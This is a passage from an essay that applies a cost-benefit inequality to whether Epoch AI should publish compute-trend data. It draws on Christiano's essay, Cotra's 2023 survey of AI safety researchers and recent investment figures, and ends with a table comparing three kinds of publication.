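and L cancels. Two people who disagree about whether a catastrophe would cost a trillion dollars or a thousand trillion should give the same answer if they agree on the other terms. A person who uses the fear of catastrophe to raise h must also raise b, unless she thinks policy can't reduce the risk.

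The same comparison works in units of time, which avoids pricing a catastrophe. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. If 0.1% more spending bought 0.1% more computing power, developers would be ahead of the trend by

ln 1.001 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.0011 years ≈ 10 hours

A 1% chance of a better policy would then justify publishing if the policy were worth more than about 40 days of extra time to prepare.

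### Adding a term for racing

Rivals can race without any new investment, so the harm needs a second part:

p × b > f × I × h + r × k

Here r is the chance that the data leads a laboratory or state to take more risk, minus the chance that it leads one to take less, and k is the cost of the extra risk in dollars. If r is 0.5% and k is $10 billion, racing adds $50 million to the harm. The total harm is then $122.5 million, more than the $100 million gain, so Epoch should not publish. At the same k, the harm equals the gain when r is about 0.28%, and no available evidence could distinguish an r of 0.2% from one of 0.4%.

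The value of r can also be negative. Someone who thinks luck plays a large part in AI research could use the race models to count racing as a reason to publish.

### Why people who agree on the facts still disagree

Sevilla supports faster AI development on balance, so for him h is negative. If h were minus ten cents in the example, the spillover would add $72.5 million to the case for publishing. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues the opposite, that a wiser civilisation would probably hold back AI capabilities a good deal as systems become very powerful. It also accepts that delay has downsides for people alive today and for humanity's long-term safety, and even on this view these must be subtracted to get h.

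People who worry about AI can also disagree about the sign of h, because faster progress now may mean slower progress later. Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, explained why in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He guessed that work which speeds up AI agents by one day now gives back about half a day later, because it uses up easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful. The net cost of one day's acceleration, measured in today's days, is then

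1 − (days given back × value of a later day) = 1 − (0.5 × 2) = 0

Christiano considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable, which would put the net cost anywhere between 1 and −0.8.

His estimate applies less well to the investment that compute data might attract. He expected more and better chips to have the opposite effect, since they also speed up later progress. If a day's acceleration now also brought later progress forward by half a day, the net harm would be 1 + (0.5 × 2) = 2. He thought buying up existing chips was different, because the next increase would have to wait for manufacturers to make more. So h depends on whether an extra dollar helps a laboratory outbid other users for chips or pays for a new chip factory, and capex figures alone don't show which.

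The benefit b depends on what a better policy would do and how long it would last. Thresholds trigger duties, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that courts could also use training compute to help decide whether a developer should have foreseen a harm. But trend data helps to enforce a rule only while the rule exists. The American executive order lasted less than fifteen months. If officials had expected five years, and the benefit built up evenly, they got about a quarter of it. In the example, b would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion and the expected gain to $25 million, well below the harm. Whether to apply the same discount to future rules depends on how long one expects them to last.

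The estimate of p depends on which grade of reliance a person accepts as evidence. Someone who thinks commissioned work usually influences decisions might set p at 5%, which makes the gain in the example $500 million. Someone who wants proof that the data was decisive might set it at 0.1%, which makes the gain $10 million.

However, the lack of proven cases does not justify a very low p. No public record shows that Epoch's data was decisive in any of eight rules or proposals: the EU's two compute figures, the American executive order, the laws of California and New York, the AI Diffusion Framework, the H200 rule and the 2024 reporting proposal. Even if it was decisive in none, and the eight were independent, that would rule out only values of p above about 31% per rule at 95% confidence, because 0.69^8 ≈ 0.05. The same caution applies to f, since nobody has shown that a chart caused a particular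 investment either.

### What AI safety researchers said in 2023

The closest evidence is about measuring AI capabilities. In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for money to study what large language models can do in the real world. She thought better measurements could speed up AI development by attracting investment or helping researchers improve their models, but that the benefits outweighed this risk.

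Before going ahead, Cotra wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse": when many people could each take a step that might be harmful, the person who most overrates it may take it even if most of the others think it is a mistake. She therefore wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, employees of AI companies and pessimists from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Thirty replied. She mainly asked whether the funding would be good or bad overall, ignoring other uses of the money. She reported the answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (RFPs are requests for proposals).

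| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The respondents were less comfortable than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, only 16 of the 30 liked the idea and 11 felt torn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who chose "Positive", wrote that he was not confident the project would do more good than harm, though he was about as confident as he ever was on such questions.

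Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the funding, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would still have been in favour, so non-response can't explain the majority. The way Cotra asked is a bigger problem. Her email said that she wanted to launch the project and thought its benefits outweighed the harm, and she could see who gave which answer. Some respondents may have been reluctant to contradict an influential funder.

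The two most sceptical replies that Cotra published came from people who did not oppose the funding. Nate Soares of MIRI answered "No idea". He thought tests of AI systems had a good chance of missing the real problems and giving a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for responding if they did find dangerous abilities. He would have preferred people to work immediately on hard limits to AI capabilities. Soares mainly doubted p and b, and did not claim that measurement would attract too much investment.

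Oliver Habryka answered "Lean positive", but his support depended on what the grants paid for. He thought a $5 million training run to make a leading language model better at acting on its own would be bad, but that smaller experiments under about $1 million were probably good. The one person who leaned against the funding did not let Cotra publish the answer. Nick Bostrom and Lennart Heim also replied, but their answers are not public either.

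These answers apply only partly to compute data. Habryka's worry doesn't apply, because Epoch can estimate the size of a training run without training anything. Soares's doubt about whether governments would respond applies fully. The benefits most respondents had in mind apply less, because a compute estimate can't show, as a test can, that a model can carry out a cyberattack. Compute data also shows rivals how much each lab can spend, a harm Cotra's email didn't mention.

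Christiano's essay has the same limitation. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the costs of acceleration. Among the benefits, he expected developers to protect their models better once they understood what the models could do, but developers learn little about that from Epoch's charts. He thought most of the acceleration came from greater interest and investment, which compute charts can also cause. His ratio should therefore be lower for compute data.

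### What has changed since the survey

According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' $210 billion of capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. They plan to spend almost three times that in 2026. If f and h had stayed the same, the harm from the spillover would have nearly tripled in two years.

The value of f may have risen too, because big technology companies now depend more on outside money. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after capex. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. The four largest spenders lost nearly $900 billion of market value after publishing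 their results. Christiano's argument that the biggest spenders respond least to public information was stronger when they could pay for everything themselves. But the investors who sold seem to have been reacting to cash flow, which Epoch's data on training compute doesn't cover.

Some people who measure AI have also changed their minds. *Measuring is not enough anymore* (2026), by a researcher who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that METR's graph of AI's growing ability to complete long tasks now helps AI companies and investors more than the public. It cites Sequoia's essay as the clearest example and names Epoch among the organisations with the same problem. The researcher recommends measurements that show how developers should change their systems, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning.

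Policymakers also pay more attention than they did in 2023. In an interview with Cotra, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, called METR's work on autonomous capabilities "very widely read in policy circles". According to Epoch AI's own review, Epoch advised the EU's AI Office in 2025 and briefed members of the US Congress and their staff. This could raise p, though by much less than readership has grown, since few readers make policy decisions. The review also lists Cotra as a member of Epoch's board, so she is no longer a neutral judge of its work.

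### Three publications compared

Publications on compute trends differ too much for a single verdict, so the table applies the inequality separately to a count of models above a compute threshold, a ranking of laboratories by compute, and a forecast that training runs can keep growing until 2030. All values are illustrative, with I at $725 billion, h at $0.10 and k at $10 billion.

| | Count of models | Ranking of laboratories | Forecast to 2030 |
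|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| b | $1 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| **Gain** | **$20 million** | **$50 million** | **$400 million** |
| f | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Harm from spillover | $0.7 million | $7.3 million | $362.5 million |
| r | 0 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Harm from racing | 0 | $50 million | $10 million |
| **Total harm** | **$0.7 million** | **$57.3 million** | **$372.5 million** |

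The count of models is the easiest figure to defend publishing. Officials can use it directly to decide how many staff to hire or whether to raise a threshold. It does not identify the leading laboratory, and an investor learns little about profits from knowing that 77 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The harm would have to be more than 25 times larger to outweigh the gain, so even someone who thinks faster AI is very dangerous could support publishing the count.

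The case for publishing the ranking is weaker. Since company figures mostly move investors' money between AI companies, f is low and the result depends on r. Epoch should publish only if r is below about 0.43%. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to worry, since players in a simplified two-player race were more inclined to develop unsafely when behind. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they warn against reading the finding as cause and effect. Also, the risk in their game fell on the player who took it, whereas a laboratory that cuts its safety tests endangers other people too.

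Officials could also get a ranking privately, so publishing it adds little to p. If governments started negotiating limits on AI development, both p and b would rise, and publishing the ranking could become worthwhile.

The forecast adds the most to both the governance gain and the harm. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch examined the compute, power and data needed to continue current trends and judged that developers could probably overcome the bottlenecks. Electricity planners and legislators need such forecasts more than other research on compute trends. Investors also find a forecast more useful than a count of models, because a laboratory that can't keep growing may never repay them.

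A forecast of growth may also help cause that growth. *Measuring is not enough anymore* compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, said in 2000 that the law had become self-fulfilling, because "everybody invests to move at least as fast as that curve suggests". One reader of the essay replied that scaling laws are different, since the effect of more compute on a model does not depend on what anyone wants. That is a good answer for scaling laws, but the yearly growth of training compute does depend on how much companies choose to spend.

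Given the numbers in the table, Epoch should publish the forecast, but the margin is narrow, and raising h from ten cents to eleven reverses the answer. Someone who shares Sevilla's favorable view of faster AI would count the extra investment as another reason to publish.
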